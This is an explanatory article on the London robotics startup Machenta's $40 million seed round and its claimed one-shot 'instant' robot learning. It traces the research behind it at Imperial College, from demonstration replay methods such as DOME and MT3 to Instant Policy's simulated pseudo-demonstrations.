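# Machenta and its plan to teach robots instantly through simulation

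## The funding round and the problem of teaching robots

Machenta is a London robotics company that grew out of research at Imperial College London. It is building an AI model meant to let a robot do a new job, such as packing a box, after seeing it done once. On 27 October 2026, Imperial announced that Machenta had raised $40 million in a seed round, a startup's first large investment from outsiders, usually made before it has much to sell. The venture capital firms Creandum and Union Square Ventures led the round together, according to *Machenta’s $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data* (Dina, 2026), which draws on Imperial's announcement and a Business Insider interview.

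Edward Johns, the chief executive, is a professor at Imperial and directs its Robot Learning Lab. He founded Machenta in late 2025 with Vitalis Vosylius, a former PhD student of his. Eleven people work at the company. It declined to disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the company investors bought for $40 million.

Machenta has no product yet, as Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Nine UK robotics companies to watch in 2026, beyond the humanoid makers* notes, so its investors are mostly betting on its research record. Kathi Wilhelm, a partner at Creandum, said that very few robotics teams have a comparable body of work. According to Carrillo (2026), in *Imperial robotics AI spinout Machenta breaks seed funding record raising £40 million*, both investors have backed large consumer companies before, Creandum with Spotify and Union Square Ventures with Etsy and Duolingo. Koetsier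 (2026) wrote in *UK Startup Bets $40 Million That It Can Train Robots ‘Instantly’*, a short summary of his Forbes report, that the money will go into scaling up the model and into a new office and laboratory in London's King's Cross. Scaling usually means training a bigger network on more data, and because Machenta makes its data in simulation, much of the cost is likely to be for computing.

The round appears to have raised $40 million, or about £31 million. Dina, working from Imperial's announcement, gives the sum in dollars, as does the headline of Tech.eu's *London robotics startup Machenta raises $40M seed investment* (2026), published on the day of the news. Carrillo, writing in Imperial's student newspaper Felix, gives it in pounds, apparently by mistake, which would make the round worth about $52 million.

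### Is it a record?

Imperial calls this the largest seed round that any UK robotics startup has raised, but startups elsewhere raised larger ones in the same year. Enigma, a San Francisco company that makes AI models for robots, launched in July with $71 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Enigma raises $71M to develop foundation models for robots* (2026). The Munich startup microagi announced $55 million that month, as reported in The Next Web's *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (2026).

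Within Britain, two companies could complicate the claim. Cenotian, which has offices in London and Dublin, announced $48 million on 1 December, five weeks after Machenta. But *Cenotian raises $48M to fund robot rollouts in Europe and the US* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pre-seed round that mixes equity with debt, for a firm that pays for other companies' factory automation up front. That is hard to call a robotics seed round, and it came too late to make Imperial's statement wrong at the time.

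Humanoid, a British maker of wheeled humanoid robots, is a harder case. It had raised $270 million in total by July 2026, including a $152 million Series A (the round that normally follows a seed), according to Tech.eu's *UK robotics startup Humanoid hits $1.35B valuation with $152M Series A* (2026). About $118 million therefore came from outside the Series A. Imperial's claim is plausible, but it is wrong if Humanoid raised more than $40 million of that in a single seed round, rather than in smaller amounts or under other labels.

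The sum is large for the UK either way. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites an August count by the news site UKTN that found Humanoid's round and a $45 million round by the laboratory-robot maker Automata made up 76% of UK robotics funding so far that year. If Humanoid's round was the Series A, the total was roughly $260 million, and Machenta's seed round equals about 15% of that.

### What Machenta says its model can do

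Johns told Business Insider that the trained model can steer a robot through a new task, such as packing a box or clearing a table, after seeing it done once, with no further training. Imperial says one model has learned packing and tidying on several kinds of robot, including humanoids. The training data comes entirely from computer-generated environments, and Dina quotes Johns as saying the model uses no "single pixel of real-world data".

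These are statements by the company and the university it came from, and "has learned packing" is a loose phrase. A company could use it in a press release whether its robot fills the box nineteen times in twenty or only every other time. Roboticists usually measure a skill by having the robot attempt the task many times, in what they call rollouts, and scoring each attempt as a success or a failure. It also matters how much the box in the test differed from the one in the demonstration. If both boxes were the same size and in the same spot, the robot could succeed by repeating the movements it had been shown.

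The claim about several robot types is interesting because a network that has learned to move one robot arm will often be useless on another. Arms differ in length, in the number of joints and in what is attached at the end. Machenta is not the only company that says it has got around this problem. Enigma says its models can run on practically any robot, and that customers can adapt them to a new machine with a fraction of the usual data, SiliconANGLE reports.

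The work goes back six years, to the laboratory at Imperial. In the early experiments, a person guided the robot through a task, and the robot then needed about 30 minutes of extra data collection before it could do the task alone. Dina writes that Johns and Vosylius founded Machenta to remove that step. This simplifies the history a little, because the laboratory also had a much faster method. In Koetsier's podcast episode *Teaching robots like humans*, Johns discusses work in which a robot learned 1,000 tasks in 24 hours, or about 86 seconds per task. With half an hour of data collection for each task, it would have taken about three weeks. However, that method works by lining up the arm with the object and replaying one recorded demonstration, so its results are not evidence about the model Machenta is now building.

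### How a robot learns to pack a box

The traditional way to make a robot arm put a bottle in an open cardboard box is to write a program that moves the arm to set coordinates, closes the gripper, lifts the bottle, moves it to a second set of coordinates and opens the gripper. This works well as long as nothing changes. If the box arrives slightly turned, or the factory switches to a taller bottle, somebody has to edit the program. SiliconANGLE gives the example of two identical arms beside conveyor belts of different sizes, which need two different configuration scripts. The engineering pays for itself in a car plant that makes the same weld for years, but often doesn't in a warehouse that packs different goods every week.

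Robot learning replaces the hand-written script with a policy, which is a program or network that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Call the observation *o*: the camera image, the angles of the joints, whether the gripper is open. Call the action *a*: a small movement of the gripper, plus a command to open or close it. The policy is a function π, and

a = π(o).

The robot evaluates this function many times a second, with a new observation each time, until the bottle is in the box. Because the camera image is part of the input, a good policy, unlike the fixed script, can adjust to a turned box.

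Where does π come from? Usually from demonstrations. A demonstration is one recorded example of the task. A person takes hold of the arm and guides it from bottle to box, or steers it by remote control, while a computer logs what the sensors register and how the arm moves. In behavioural cloning, the standard method, engineers cut many such recordings into pairs, each with an observation and the action that followed it. A 20-second demonstration logged ten times a second gives 200 pairs. They then train a network with weights θ (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that its output comes close to the recorded action on every pair. In the simplest version, that means choosing θ to make the sum of squared errors small:

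Σ (π_θ(o) − a)², added up over all the pairs.

After training, the skill of packing this box sits in the weights.

The problem is that this takes many recordings. If the bottle stood to the left of the box in every demonstration, the network has no examples of bottles on the right to learn from. Small errors also compound. Once the gripper drifts a centimetre off the usual path, the camera produces images unlike any in the recordings, so the network's next movement is a worse guess and the drift grows. People therefore record the same job many times, varying the bottle, the box and the lighting. Koetsier speaks of hundreds or even thousands of demonstrations, and of days or weeks for each task. If the factory also wants the arm to fold the box's lid, people have to repeat much of the work.

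Language models avoided this problem by training on so much varied material that a new task is never entirely new. They had the internet to train on, but it has no comparable collection of robot movements. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg puts the gap at 100,000 years of data, The Next Web reports. Robot recordings are also costly to make, and companies sometimes build mock production lines just to film robots working on them, according to SiliconANGLE. Several startups, including microagi, now pay people to film themselves doing physical work, and much of the industry is betting that enough footage will close the gap.

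### Simulated practice and a single example

Machenta's alternative has two parts, and it needs both.

The first is simulation. A simulator is a program that calculates how objects move, collide and fall, and that can draw what a camera would see from any position. Inside it, an arm can pack a virtual bottle into a virtual box thousands of times, with a different bottle and box each time. Producing more data then takes more computers instead of more workers. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the differences between simulation and reality that make a policy fail on a real robot. For example, virtual cardboard may not bend or slip in the gripper exactly as real cardboard does.

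Simulation alone would not get a robot to learn from one example. Engineers could build a virtual packing bench, generate a million simulated demonstrations and train a policy on them by behavioural cloning. That would give them a robot that packs boxes. To get one that tidies tables, they would have to build a virtual table and train again. The data would be cheaper, but specialists would still have to do this work for each new task.

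So the second part is in-context learning, which means doing a new task from examples given as input, without any change to the network's weights. Anyone who has pasted two reformatted addresses into a chatbot and asked it to do the third in the same style has used it. For a robot, the demonstration *D* becomes an input next to the current observation:

a = π_θ(o, D).

In behavioural cloning, θ holds the skill of packing a box. Here θ is supposed to hold the more general skill of following a demonstration, and *D* contains the demonstration of packing a box. If the operator replaces *D* with a recording of somebody tidying a table, the network should tidy the table without any change to its weights. Machenta calls its network a Vision-Demo-Action (VDA) model, according to *UK Startup Bets $40 Million That It Can Train Robots ‘Instantly’* (Koetsier, 2026), another short summary of the Forbes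 report. The model takes camera input and a demonstration and outputs robot actions.

In Imperial's announcement, Johns said that intelligence is less about what one can already do than about how quickly one can learn something new. By that standard, a robot that has a thousand stored skills but needs a week of training to learn another is not very intelligent. A factory manager might still prefer that robot if it already has the skills the factory needs.

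If the method is in-context learning in the usual sense, the network retains nothing about the box, so the system has to store the recording and feed it back in whenever the robot packs. Koetsier writes that one demonstration is enough for the robot to understand the task "for good", but that would be true only as long as the system keeps the recording. This may be an advantage in practice, since an operator can delete or replace a recording without affecting any other skill. But the robot also depends heavily on that one recording, and a single demonstration cannot show which of its details matter. The person may have put the bottle in the left corner of the box because it has to go there, or for no reason at all, and the network has to infer which from what it learned in pretraining.

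Machenta has likened its technology to "physical vibe coding", Tech.eu reports. Vibe coding means telling an AI model in ordinary words what a program should do and letting the model write the code. Machenta's users likewise need no engineering knowledge, but they show the robot what to do instead of describing it. They are supposed to need only one demonstration, while vibe coders usually go back and forth with the model several times. Nvidia's GR00T, which SiliconANGLE mentions, lets people configure a robot with written prompts. Words are quicker to give than a demonstration, but it is hard to describe in a sentence how far to tilt a bottle so that it clears the flap.

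### What "instantly" measures

Machenta calls its field "instant robot learning", but "instant" can mislead because teaching a robot this way involves three separate periods of time.

The longest stage is pretraining, the one-off training of the general model in simulation. Machenta does this before any customer is involved, and it is far from instant. Next, a person shows the robot the job. This takes as long as the person needs to do it once, perhaps a minute for the bottle and the box, plus the time to set up the bench. Finally, the robot packs the box itself. It may be quicker than a person or a good deal slower, and Machenta's claims about learning don't cover how fast it works.

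"Instantly" refers only to the time between demonstrating a task and the robot performing it. With behavioural cloning, that takes days or weeks, because it includes collecting all the other demonstrations and training the network on them. In the early experiments at Imperial, it took about half an hour, and Machenta says its model reduces the wait to roughly nothing. Koetsier writes that a factory robot might then be retasked in minutes if the approach delivers, which is consistent with Machenta's claim because setup and the demonstration itself would still take minutes. That estimate assumes that the first demonstration works. If the robot drops every third bottle, someone will have to repeat the demonstration or stand by to help, which reduces the time saved.

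Koetsier describes the demonstration differently in two summaries of the same Forbes article, as "one human demo" in one and "a single digital demo" in the other. In the latter, Koetsier also says that the robot needs no real-world demonstration, so the two summaries can't both be right. The difference matters to a customer because a digital demonstration would mean that somebody had to build a virtual copy of the packing bench before the robot could learn to pack. That is specialist work and hard to reconcile with retasking in minutes.

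More likely, the demonstration is physical, the pretraining is simulated, and the second summary confused the two. Dina describes them separately, with a model that is trained on simulated data and then has to see the task done once. The early experiments at Imperial also began with a person guiding a real robot. A physical demonstration is consistent with the line about using no pixel of real-world data if that line refers to training, because the user's recording is an input given to the network after training and doesn't change its weights.

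The accounts of the round leave unclear how the task is demonstrated. "Seeing the task done" could mean that a person guides the robot's arm through the packing, or that a person packs the box by hand in front of a camera. The second would be far more convenient, since anyone on the factory floor could do it without touching the robot. It would also be harder for the model, which would have to translate the actions of a human hand into actions for a gripper with two metal fingers.

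## Teaching by aligning the arm and replaying one demonstration

Before Machenta existed, Johns's laboratory spent about five years on a simpler way of learning from one demonstration. Suppose a person shows a robot how to push a plug into a socket, and somebody then moves the socket. The plug still has to travel the same distance in the same direction relative to the socket. If the robot can first bring the plug to the same starting position relative to the socket, just in front of it, it can replay the recorded motion without having learned anything about plugs.

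The robot must still find the starting point. Its end-effector, the gripper, hand or tool at the end of the arm, has to match a pose, meaning both a position and an orientation. Between 2021 and 2025 the laboratory found ways to do this faster and for more kinds of object, while the playback hardly changed.

### The early system and its extra data

*Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning* (Johns, 2021) splits a task into an approach and an interaction. The arm can approach the socket from the left or from above, as long as it reaches the pose where the interaction begins, which Johns called the bottleneck. The robot then copies the interaction from the demonstration, because the exact path matters there.

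To find it, the robot used a camera on its wrist. After the demonstration, it moved the camera above the object along 100 straight paths, taking pictures. The arm's joint angles give the wrist's position at every moment, so a computer could label each picture, without human help, with the movement still needed to reach the bottleneck. Johns trained one network to predict this movement from a picture, and another, using only close-up pictures, to make a last correction before the replay.

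Johns tested eight tasks with the object in 20 different poses each, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time on average. It placed a lid on a bottle, lifted the lid of a box and scooped up a small bag every time. It got a plug into a socket 9 times in 20, and he thought it would have succeeded less often if the socket had been fixed to the table. It put a wooden knife into its rack only twice. The slot was thin, and the rack was so plain that its orientation was hard to judge from a picture.

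This is probably the early system that Dina described as needing about 30 minutes of extra data collection, since the date and procedure both fit. But Johns's paper gives no time in minutes, and the laboratory built other systems that gathered their own data after one demonstration. The closest published figure is in *Demonstrate Once, Imitate Immediately (DOME)*, where Valassakis, Papagiannis and colleagues (2022) gave Coarse-to-Fine 40 minutes to collect pictures and trained its networks for another 18.5 minutes on average. An operator would therefore have waited about an hour.

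### Removing the wait

Coarse-to-Fine was slow because its networks had to learn each new object from scratch. DOME, a system by Valassakis and colleagues, uses networks that can compare pictures of any object. They compare the live view with a picture of the object taken from the bottleneck during the demonstration. A segmentation network picks out the object in the live view, and a servoing network estimates how far the arm must shift, rise or turn for the two pictures to match. The arm moves a little, takes a new picture and repeats this until they match. Then it replays the demonstration.

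Comparing two pictures works the same way for a hammer as for a cup, so the laboratory could train both networks before any demonstration. It trained them entirely in simulation, on 240,000 examples of random virtual objects under varied lighting, many of them surrounded by clutter.

DOME succeeded about 98% of the time across seven tasks, each tested with 30 object poses. Coarse-to-Fine succeeded about 75% of the time when the object stood alone and 28% when other objects were nearby, since its training images contained no clutter. Behavioural cloning from a single demonstration failed in all 210 attempts.

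DOME was instant in Machenta's sense of the word three years before the company existed, but it worked only under narrow conditions. The object had to be the same one used in the demonstration and lie within a patch of about 20 by 15 cm, and the camera had to look straight down at it. A wrist camera is also of little use when the gripper is holding something that blocks its view.

In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Vitiello, Dreczkowski and Johns (2023) moved the camera off the arm. A fixed depth camera, which records distance as well as colour, takes one picture before the demonstration and one before the robot's own attempt. Software uses the two pictures to estimate how the object has moved and turned, then shifts and turns the whole recorded motion in the same way. They call this trajectory transfer. On ten everyday tasks, including scooping an egg from a pan and sliding a plate into a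 dish rack, it beat DOME by 22% on average.

### The geometry of alignment

The calculation is short. Let *T* be the pose of the gripper and *O* the pose of the object, each written as a matrix that holds a position and an orientation. In the demonstration, the gripper's pose relative to the object was

O_demo⁻¹ T_demo.

The robot should stand in the same relation to the object in its new pose, so

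O_new⁻¹ T_new = O_demo⁻¹ T_demo.

Multiplying both sides by O_new gives

T_new = Δ T_demo, where Δ = O_new O_demo⁻¹.

Δ is the shift and turn that take the object from its old pose to its new one. The robot multiplies the demonstrated gripper pose by Δ to get the new gripper pose. The software only has to estimate Δ, so nobody needs to supply a 3D model of the object or decide which side is its front.

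For example, suppose an object's centre lies 40 cm to the right of the robot's base, and the demonstration began with the gripper 20 cm to the right of that centre. Somebody then pushes the object 30 cm forward, away from the robot, and gives it a quarter turn anticlockwise, so the side that faced right now faces forward. The gripper must still start 20 cm from the centre on that same side, so it moves to a point 40 cm to the right of the base and 50 cm forward, and makes the same quarter turn.

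Now suppose the software finds the centre correctly but estimates the turn as 95° instead of 90°. The gripper ends up 5° too far round a circle of radius 20 cm, and its distance from the right spot is

2 × 20 cm × sin(2.5°) ≈ 1.7 cm.

It also points 5° off. That hardly matters when a robot wipes a table, but a plug has to line up with its socket to within millimetres. In the podcast interview, Johns told Koetsier that the tasks his robots could do so far needed a precision of maybe half a centimetre. Even for that precision, at 20 cm from the centre, the robot has to get the turn right to within about 1.4°.

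Vitiello and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by having the robot start its replay from slightly wrong positions about 1,500 times. They calculated that an error of only 2° in the estimated pose cuts average success on the ten tasks to about 50%, as does an error of about 2 cm in position. The effect of the 2° error seems large, given that 2° would move the gripper just 0.7 cm in the worked example. The likely reason is that their camera was 80 cm from the objects. If the error rotates the estimated pose around the camera instead of around the object's own centre, 2° shifts it by 2.8 cm.

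### Choosing among many demonstrations

Trajectory transfer handled one task at a time. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) extended it with Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), in which a robot stores many demonstrations and picks one when it needs it. *Science Robotics* published the paper that November, and both of Machenta's founders are among its four authors.

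When the robot is told to pour from a kettle into a mug, a depth camera on its head photographs the scene, and software cuts out the target object, here the mug. The software converts that part of the picture into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the object's visible surface. It then considers only the stored demonstrations whose written descriptions name the same skill, which may leave several recordings of pouring into different mugs. A network has turned the point cloud from each recording into a list of numbers, so that similar shapes in similar poses get similar lists. The software picks the recording whose list is closest to that of the mug on the table.

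A pose estimator that the team trained in simulation for the 2023 study gives a first estimate of Δ. Its average error in the earlier tests was more than 9°, so a standard matching algorithm refines the estimate by nudging one point cloud until it lies over the other. The arm then moves to the starting pose and repeats the recorded gripper velocities. This replay is open-loop, meaning the robot doesn't use new observations to correct its movements, as it would in closed-loop control.

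When the system has no recording for a mug, it replays the one for the most similar mug in storage. This works more often than one might expect, because most mugs have handles in about the same place and a small difference in size rarely makes the grasp fail.

### Five methods compared

Unlike ordinary behavioural cloning, MT3 splits the task into phases and replays a recording instead of computing movements with a network. To find out which of these differences helps, Dreczkowski and colleagues ran 3,450 rollouts on a real robot with 70 objects. They built four methods that split the task, using either cloning or a retrieved demonstration for each phase, and compared them with a single network trained by behavioural cloning on whole movements. To help the networks that had to learn the approach, they also gave them 1,000 simulated approach paths for every real demonstration.

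In one experiment, the team taught 12 tasks with between 1 and 50 demonstrations each, then tested the robot on those tasks and on 8 more with new objects. MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than every other method with 50. Splitting also helped by itself, as two cloning networks, one for each phase, did better than a single network of the same design that learned both. The team estimates that splitting made learning roughly ten times more data-efficient when there were fewer than ten demonstrations per task.

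In another experiment, they spread 150 demonstrations over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. The single network did better with more variety. With 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks, it did about as well as it had with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. As the number of tasks grew, MT3 got better with new objects but worse with familiar ones. When the stored recordings included more similar objects, the software sometimes chose a recording of the wrong object because that object had stood in a more convenient pose.

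The percentages in these comparisons are rough. In the experiment with 12 tasks, each success rate for new objects comes from 24 attempts, so a measured 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The ranking is more trustworthy, because MT3 did better with every amount of data the team tried. But the single network learned its movements only from these demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how MT3 would compare with a large model already trained on recordings from many other robots.

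### A thousand tasks in 17 hours

The team then taught one robot 1,000 tasks with a single demonstration each, which took 17 hours, or about 61 seconds per task. By their count, three well-known cloning systems had needed 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. At 61 seconds per demonstration, recording 200 demonstrations for each of 1,000 tasks would take about 3,400 hours.

A "task" here means one kind of motion on one particular object, so stirring a spoon in ten different mugs counts as ten tasks. The thousand tasks cover 534 kinds of motion and 402 objects. Each task contains only one interaction, so packing a bottle would count as two tasks, picking it up and placing it in the box. The second would start with the bottle already in the gripper.

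Some other program therefore has to put the tasks in sequence. In a small trial without a robot, Dreczkowski and colleagues asked the language model Grok 3 to do this. It produced a sensible plan for making toast, which was to put the bread in the toaster, take it out and place it on a plate. But its plan for a cocktail had the robot pour from a measuring cup it had never picked up, while still holding the bottle.

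In the main test, the robot attempted every task twice, under changing light and with 5 to 20 unrelated objects on the table. It succeeded in 78.25% of these 2,000 rollouts. In another 200 rollouts, on 100 tasks with unseen objects, it succeeded in 68%. The unseen objects belonged to familiar categories, so the robot still had at least one recording to work from.

These averages would be low for factory work, but they hide large differences between tasks. Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping consistently succeeded more than 80% of the time. The robot attempted each task only twice, which is too few to show how reliable it is at any one of the thousand tasks, such as putting a coin into a piggy bank. The team also turned the objects by no more than 45° from their pose in the demonstration, the same range they had used to train the pose estimator. Their earlier comparisons had included turns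 of up to 180°, but this test gives little evidence of how the robot handles an object placed back to front.

### Why the other attempts failed

The robot failed in 435 of the 2,000 rollouts on tasks it had learned. An expert reviewed each failure and judged where the process had gone wrong. The table gives the published shares and the number of rollouts each implies.

| Cause | Share of failures | Rollouts |
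|---|---|---|
| The software chose the wrong demonstration | 22.3% | 97 |
| It failed to cut out the object properly | 19.5% | 85 |
| It misjudged the object's pose | 23.9% | 104 |
| "Remaining" failures, mostly in tasks with a held object | 29% | 126 |
| No cause given in the text | 5.3% | 23 |

The four published shares add up to 94.7%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because each share corresponds almost exactly to a whole number of rollouts out of 435. The written account therefore omits 23 failures. They may belong with the "remaining" failures, which would then make up 34.3%, but this is unclear from the text.

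At least 286 of the failures, about two thirds, began before the replay. If the software had always chosen the right recording and located the object correctly, the success rate could have risen to at most about 93%. Some of that improvement would be easy to get, because a user who teaches one task and runs it straight away doesn't need the robot to choose among recordings. Dreczkowski and colleagues also expect better vision models to reduce errors in cutting objects out of the image, which came mainly from transparent objects and cluttered scenes.

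The errors in pose are harder to eliminate. The estimator fits an object's overall shape, and a kettle is mostly a round body with a small spout. The estimator can match the body well and still get the kettle the wrong way round, so the robot reaches for the spout instead of the handle.

### Where replay breaks down

Of the 126 "remaining" failures, 88 came from tasks in which the robot was already holding something. Δ describes how the target has moved but contains no information about the object in the gripper. If a plug sits 5 mm lower in the gripper than it did in the demonstration, the robot can bring the gripper to the right pose and still miss the socket by 5 mm.

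The same lack of correction makes precise insertion difficult. A person who misses the socket feels the plug touch the rim and shifts it until it slides in. A robot replaying fixed velocities keeps pushing in the original direction, so any initial error remains. In wiping, by contrast, an error of a centimetre only moves the stroke slightly to one side.

Replaying a demonstration from a perfect starting position may still fail with soft objects. A single displacement Δ can describe how a mug has moved, but not the many ways a pair of shorts can bunch up. The fabric also moves as the robot handles it, in ways that depend on its stiffness, which a camera can't measure. One of the thousand tasks was to put a book into a backpack, using the book to lift the flap on the way in. The robot often failed because flaps on similar-looking backpacks behaved differently.

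MT3 also can't blend recordings, so if a new object needs a motion halfway between two stored ones, the robot will replay one of the two. It also wouldn't steer around an obstacle that appeared in the path of the replay. Dreczkowski and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect that the robot would usually hit the obstacle.

Replay has practical advantages. An operator can compare the two overlaid point clouds before the interaction begins and stop the robot if they don't match. Apart from the approach, the robot makes only motions that someone demonstrated. Adding a task requires one more recording but no retraining.

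### Why more data should favour behavioural cloning

MT3 led in every comparison, but Dreczkowski and colleagues expect a single cloning network to overtake it with enough data, based on how the success rates grew. The split methods improved quickly over the first ten demonstrations per task and had levelled off by about 50. The single network improved slowly at first and then faster between 10 and 50, but was still behind at 50. The researchers don't say how many demonstrations it would need to overtake MT3, only that the number would depend on how many tasks the robot had to learn and how similar those tasks were.

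Their explanation is convincing. With MT3, the robot follows just one recording at a time, so a larger collection helps only by making it more likely that one recording fits the situation. A network that trains on all the recordings can learn what they have in common, such as how a hand approaches different kinds of handle, and apply it to an object that matches none of them. Three demonstrations give the network little to learn from, while the fixed split into alignment and interaction gives the robot structure that the network would have to learn. With thousands of demonstrations, the same split may limit the robot's performance.

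MT3's 78% success rate does not show how well Machenta's model would work, because that model, as the company describes it, must generate its own movements. In the thousand-task experiment, simulation only helped train the software that locates and compares objects, and the movements during the interaction came from a person's recording. Johns told Koetsier that MT3 was "a different kind of method" from Instant Policy, the laboratory's in-context learning network. Machenta's model might adjust to a slipping plug, which MT3 could not do, but it might also fail at a simple placement that MT3 would have copied correctly.

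## Generating training data in simulation

MT3 needed only one recording per task, but an in-context learning network must be pretrained on many groups of trajectories, with the gripper in each group doing the same thing in different scenes. Recording enough of these by hand would take years, so *Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024) generated them in simulation instead.

They published this method about a year before founding Machenta and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The company's current pipeline may be quite different.

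### How the program invents a task

The program picks two random objects from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models, and places them randomly on a flat surface. It then chooses two to six waypoints, which are gripper poses on or near the objects, and marks at least one as a place where the gripper opens or closes. The list of waypoints alone defines the task, which Vosylius and Johns call a pseudo-task because it may serve no purpose.

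Next, a virtual gripper starts from a random pose and moves through the waypoints in order. When the gripper closes, the program attaches the nearest object to it until the gripper opens. The path between waypoints may be straight, curved or wrapped around a sphere. Three virtual depth cameras record the objects as point clouds at steps of 1 cm and 3° along the way. This produces a pseudo-demonstration, a computer-generated trajectory that resembles a manipulation task.

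The program then moves the objects, picks a new starting pose and runs the gripper through the same waypoints again. The waypoints stay fixed relative to the objects. If *O*ᵢ is an object's pose in trajectory *i*, and *W* is a waypoint's pose relative to that object, the gripper has to reach

Tᵢ = Oᵢ W.

Trajectory transfer used the same relation to calculate where the arm should go. Here, the program uses it to generate examples that a network can learn the relation from.

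Suppose the program has picked a mug and a model aeroplane. The gripper closes on the mug's handle, 4 cm to the right of the mug's centre, and opens at the aeroplane's wing tip, 10 cm to the right of the aeroplane's centre. "Right" is relative to each object and rotates with it. The table gives three such trajectories, with positions in centimetres to the right of the robot's base and forward from it. Positive turns are anticlockwise, and the table omits heights.

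| Trajectory | Mug | Gripper closes at | Aeroplane | Gripper opens at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 40), not turned | (4, 40) | (30, 50), not turned | (40, 50) |
| 2 | (−20, 50), turned 30° | (−16.5, 52) | (10, 30), turned −60° | (15, 21.3) |
| 3 | (25, 35), turned −30° | (28.5, 33) | (−15, 45), turned 30° | (−6.3, 50) |

During training, the network receives trajectories 1 and 2 as context and has to predict the gripper's movements in trajectory 3. If a pseudo-task has *N* trajectories, *N* − 1 serve as context and the last one contains the correct movements. The straight line from handle to wing tip in trajectory 3 is about 39 cm long, so at 1 cm per step the network has about 39 movements to predict.

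In trajectory 1 the gripper closed at (4, 40), but in trajectory 3 that spot is bare table, so copying coordinates doesn't work. To get a low error, the network has to relate the gripper to the shapes around it, closing on the handle and opening at the wing tip. It can't memorise the answers either, because the program keeps generating new pseudo-tasks and discarding the old ones.

### Why the movements can be impossible

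The virtual gripper may pass through the mug on its way to the handle, or lift an aeroplane it has barely touched. The program ignores weight and friction, and doesn't check whether a real arm could make the movement. Such data would ruin behavioural cloning, because the robot would learn the impossible grasps. Vosylius and Johns argue that in-context learning can tolerate them, because training only has to teach the network to do what the context shows. A later demonstration on a real robot shows where to grip a real mug, and it must be feasible because somebody has just carried it out.

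The argument is good as long as the robot's situation is a rearranged version of the one in the demonstration, but it is weaker when the demonstration doesn't show what to do. A person who picks up a mug cleanly, for example, doesn't show how to recover if it slips out. Vosylius and Johns found that, without a correction, their robot never tried to grasp an object again after closing its gripper. They therefore gave the network a false gripper state in 10% of the data, open when it should have been closed or the reverse. In 30% of trajectories, they also knocked the gripper off its path and added the movements that would bring it back. So some of the robot's behaviour does come from pretraining, and the researchers had to think of it in advance.

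Half of the pseudo-tasks are only partly random. The program follows rules that make their waypoints look roughly like grasping, pick-and-place, opening or closing. Vosylius and Johns added these rules so that the network would learn common skills more efficiently.

The laboratory has since moved further towards realism. In *SynthICL*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2026), including Johns, replaced the random grasps with ones that GraspNet, an existing grasp-finding system, had worked out for each object. They reasoned that unnatural grasps lower the quality of the data and may make the network learn less well. But they kept the rest of the method, including objects that stick to the gripper. It seems the trajectories don't have to be feasible, but it helps if they look plausible.

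### Could random tasks cover all real ones?

Vosylius and Johns suggest that, in theory, enough randomisation would make the "convex hull" of the generated trajectories contain every task a user might demonstrate. A trajectory is a long list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with many dimensions. The convex hull of the points x₁, …, xₙ is the set of all their weighted averages:

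x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, where no λ is negative and the λs add up to 1.

If a new task lies inside the hull, the network can in a loose sense interpolate between things it has seen.

This guarantee is weak, because a path can lie inside the hull and still be wrong. If one path curves round a vase on the left and another mirrors it on the right, their average lies inside the hull but runs through the vase. The pseudo-demonstrations include no collision avoidance, and this caused failures in RLBench, a standard set of simulated robot tasks that does calculate physics. When the robot had to turn on a lamp, it sometimes headed straight for the button and hit the lamp.

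The program also left a good deal unrandomised. Scenes had two objects, which the program turned by no more than 60° either way. Vosylius and Johns restricted the objects in their RLBench tests to the same range. Packing two bottles would exceed the limit of six waypoints, because a gripper needs about four to grasp a bottle, lift it, carry it over the box and release it.

More randomisation could remove those limits, but it can't add quantities that the trajectories don't contain. A pseudo-demonstration records the gripper's pose, whether it is open, and the visible shapes. It contains no forces, so pressing a sponge hard on a table gives nearly the same record as barely touching the table. It contains no friction either, so a heavy bottle never slides out of the gripper. Cloth is as difficult here as it was for replay, because a waypoint needs an object with a single pose. The network can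 copy the tilt of a jug, but its training doesn't connect the tilt to the rising level of liquid in the glass.

Vosylius and Johns list long tasks, very tight tolerances and complicated contact among the method's limitations. They think better pseudo-demonstrations and extra inputs, such as force readings, could fix many of them. That is plausible, but a program has to calculate forces to produce realistic ones, and the current way of generating data takes little compute largely because it skips that calculation.

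### More data and larger networks

The main training run took about five days on one GeForce RTX 3080 Ti, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming. In that time the network trained on roughly 700,000 different trajectories, or 1.6 per second. A person working 40 hours a week would need nearly six years to record that many demonstrations at 61 seconds each, the rate in the thousand-task experiment.

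To test further scaling, Vosylius and Johns trained networks with 69 million, 117 million and 178 million weights. They measured each network's error on pseudo-demonstrations kept out of training. The error fell with longer training and with larger networks. Because the program generates new data throughout training, longer training also means more data, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

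Success on RLBench tasks rose with training time until it reached a plateau. The network with 117 million weights reached a significantly higher plateau than the smallest one, but increasing the size to 178 million made only a minor difference. Vosylius and Johns describe these changes in success rate without giving percentages. The larger networks kept getting better at predicting invented tasks, but beyond some point this no longer helped with tasks that people would recognise. They concluded that they needed more diverse and representative data. They can generate an almost infinite number of trajectories, but all of them come from the same few rules. If Machenta's pipeline still resembles this one, spending the new money on computers alone would probably bring little improvement.

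Adding a small amount of other data helped far more. Vosylius and Johns took 20 demonstrations from each of 12 RLBench tasks and trained the network further on an equal mix of these and pseudo-demonstrations. They then tested it on those 12 tasks and 12 others, with 100 rollouts per task.

| Average success in RLBench | Pseudo-demonstrations only | With 240 RLBench demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 tasks in the added data | 79% | 97% |
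| The 12 other tasks | 64% | 82% |

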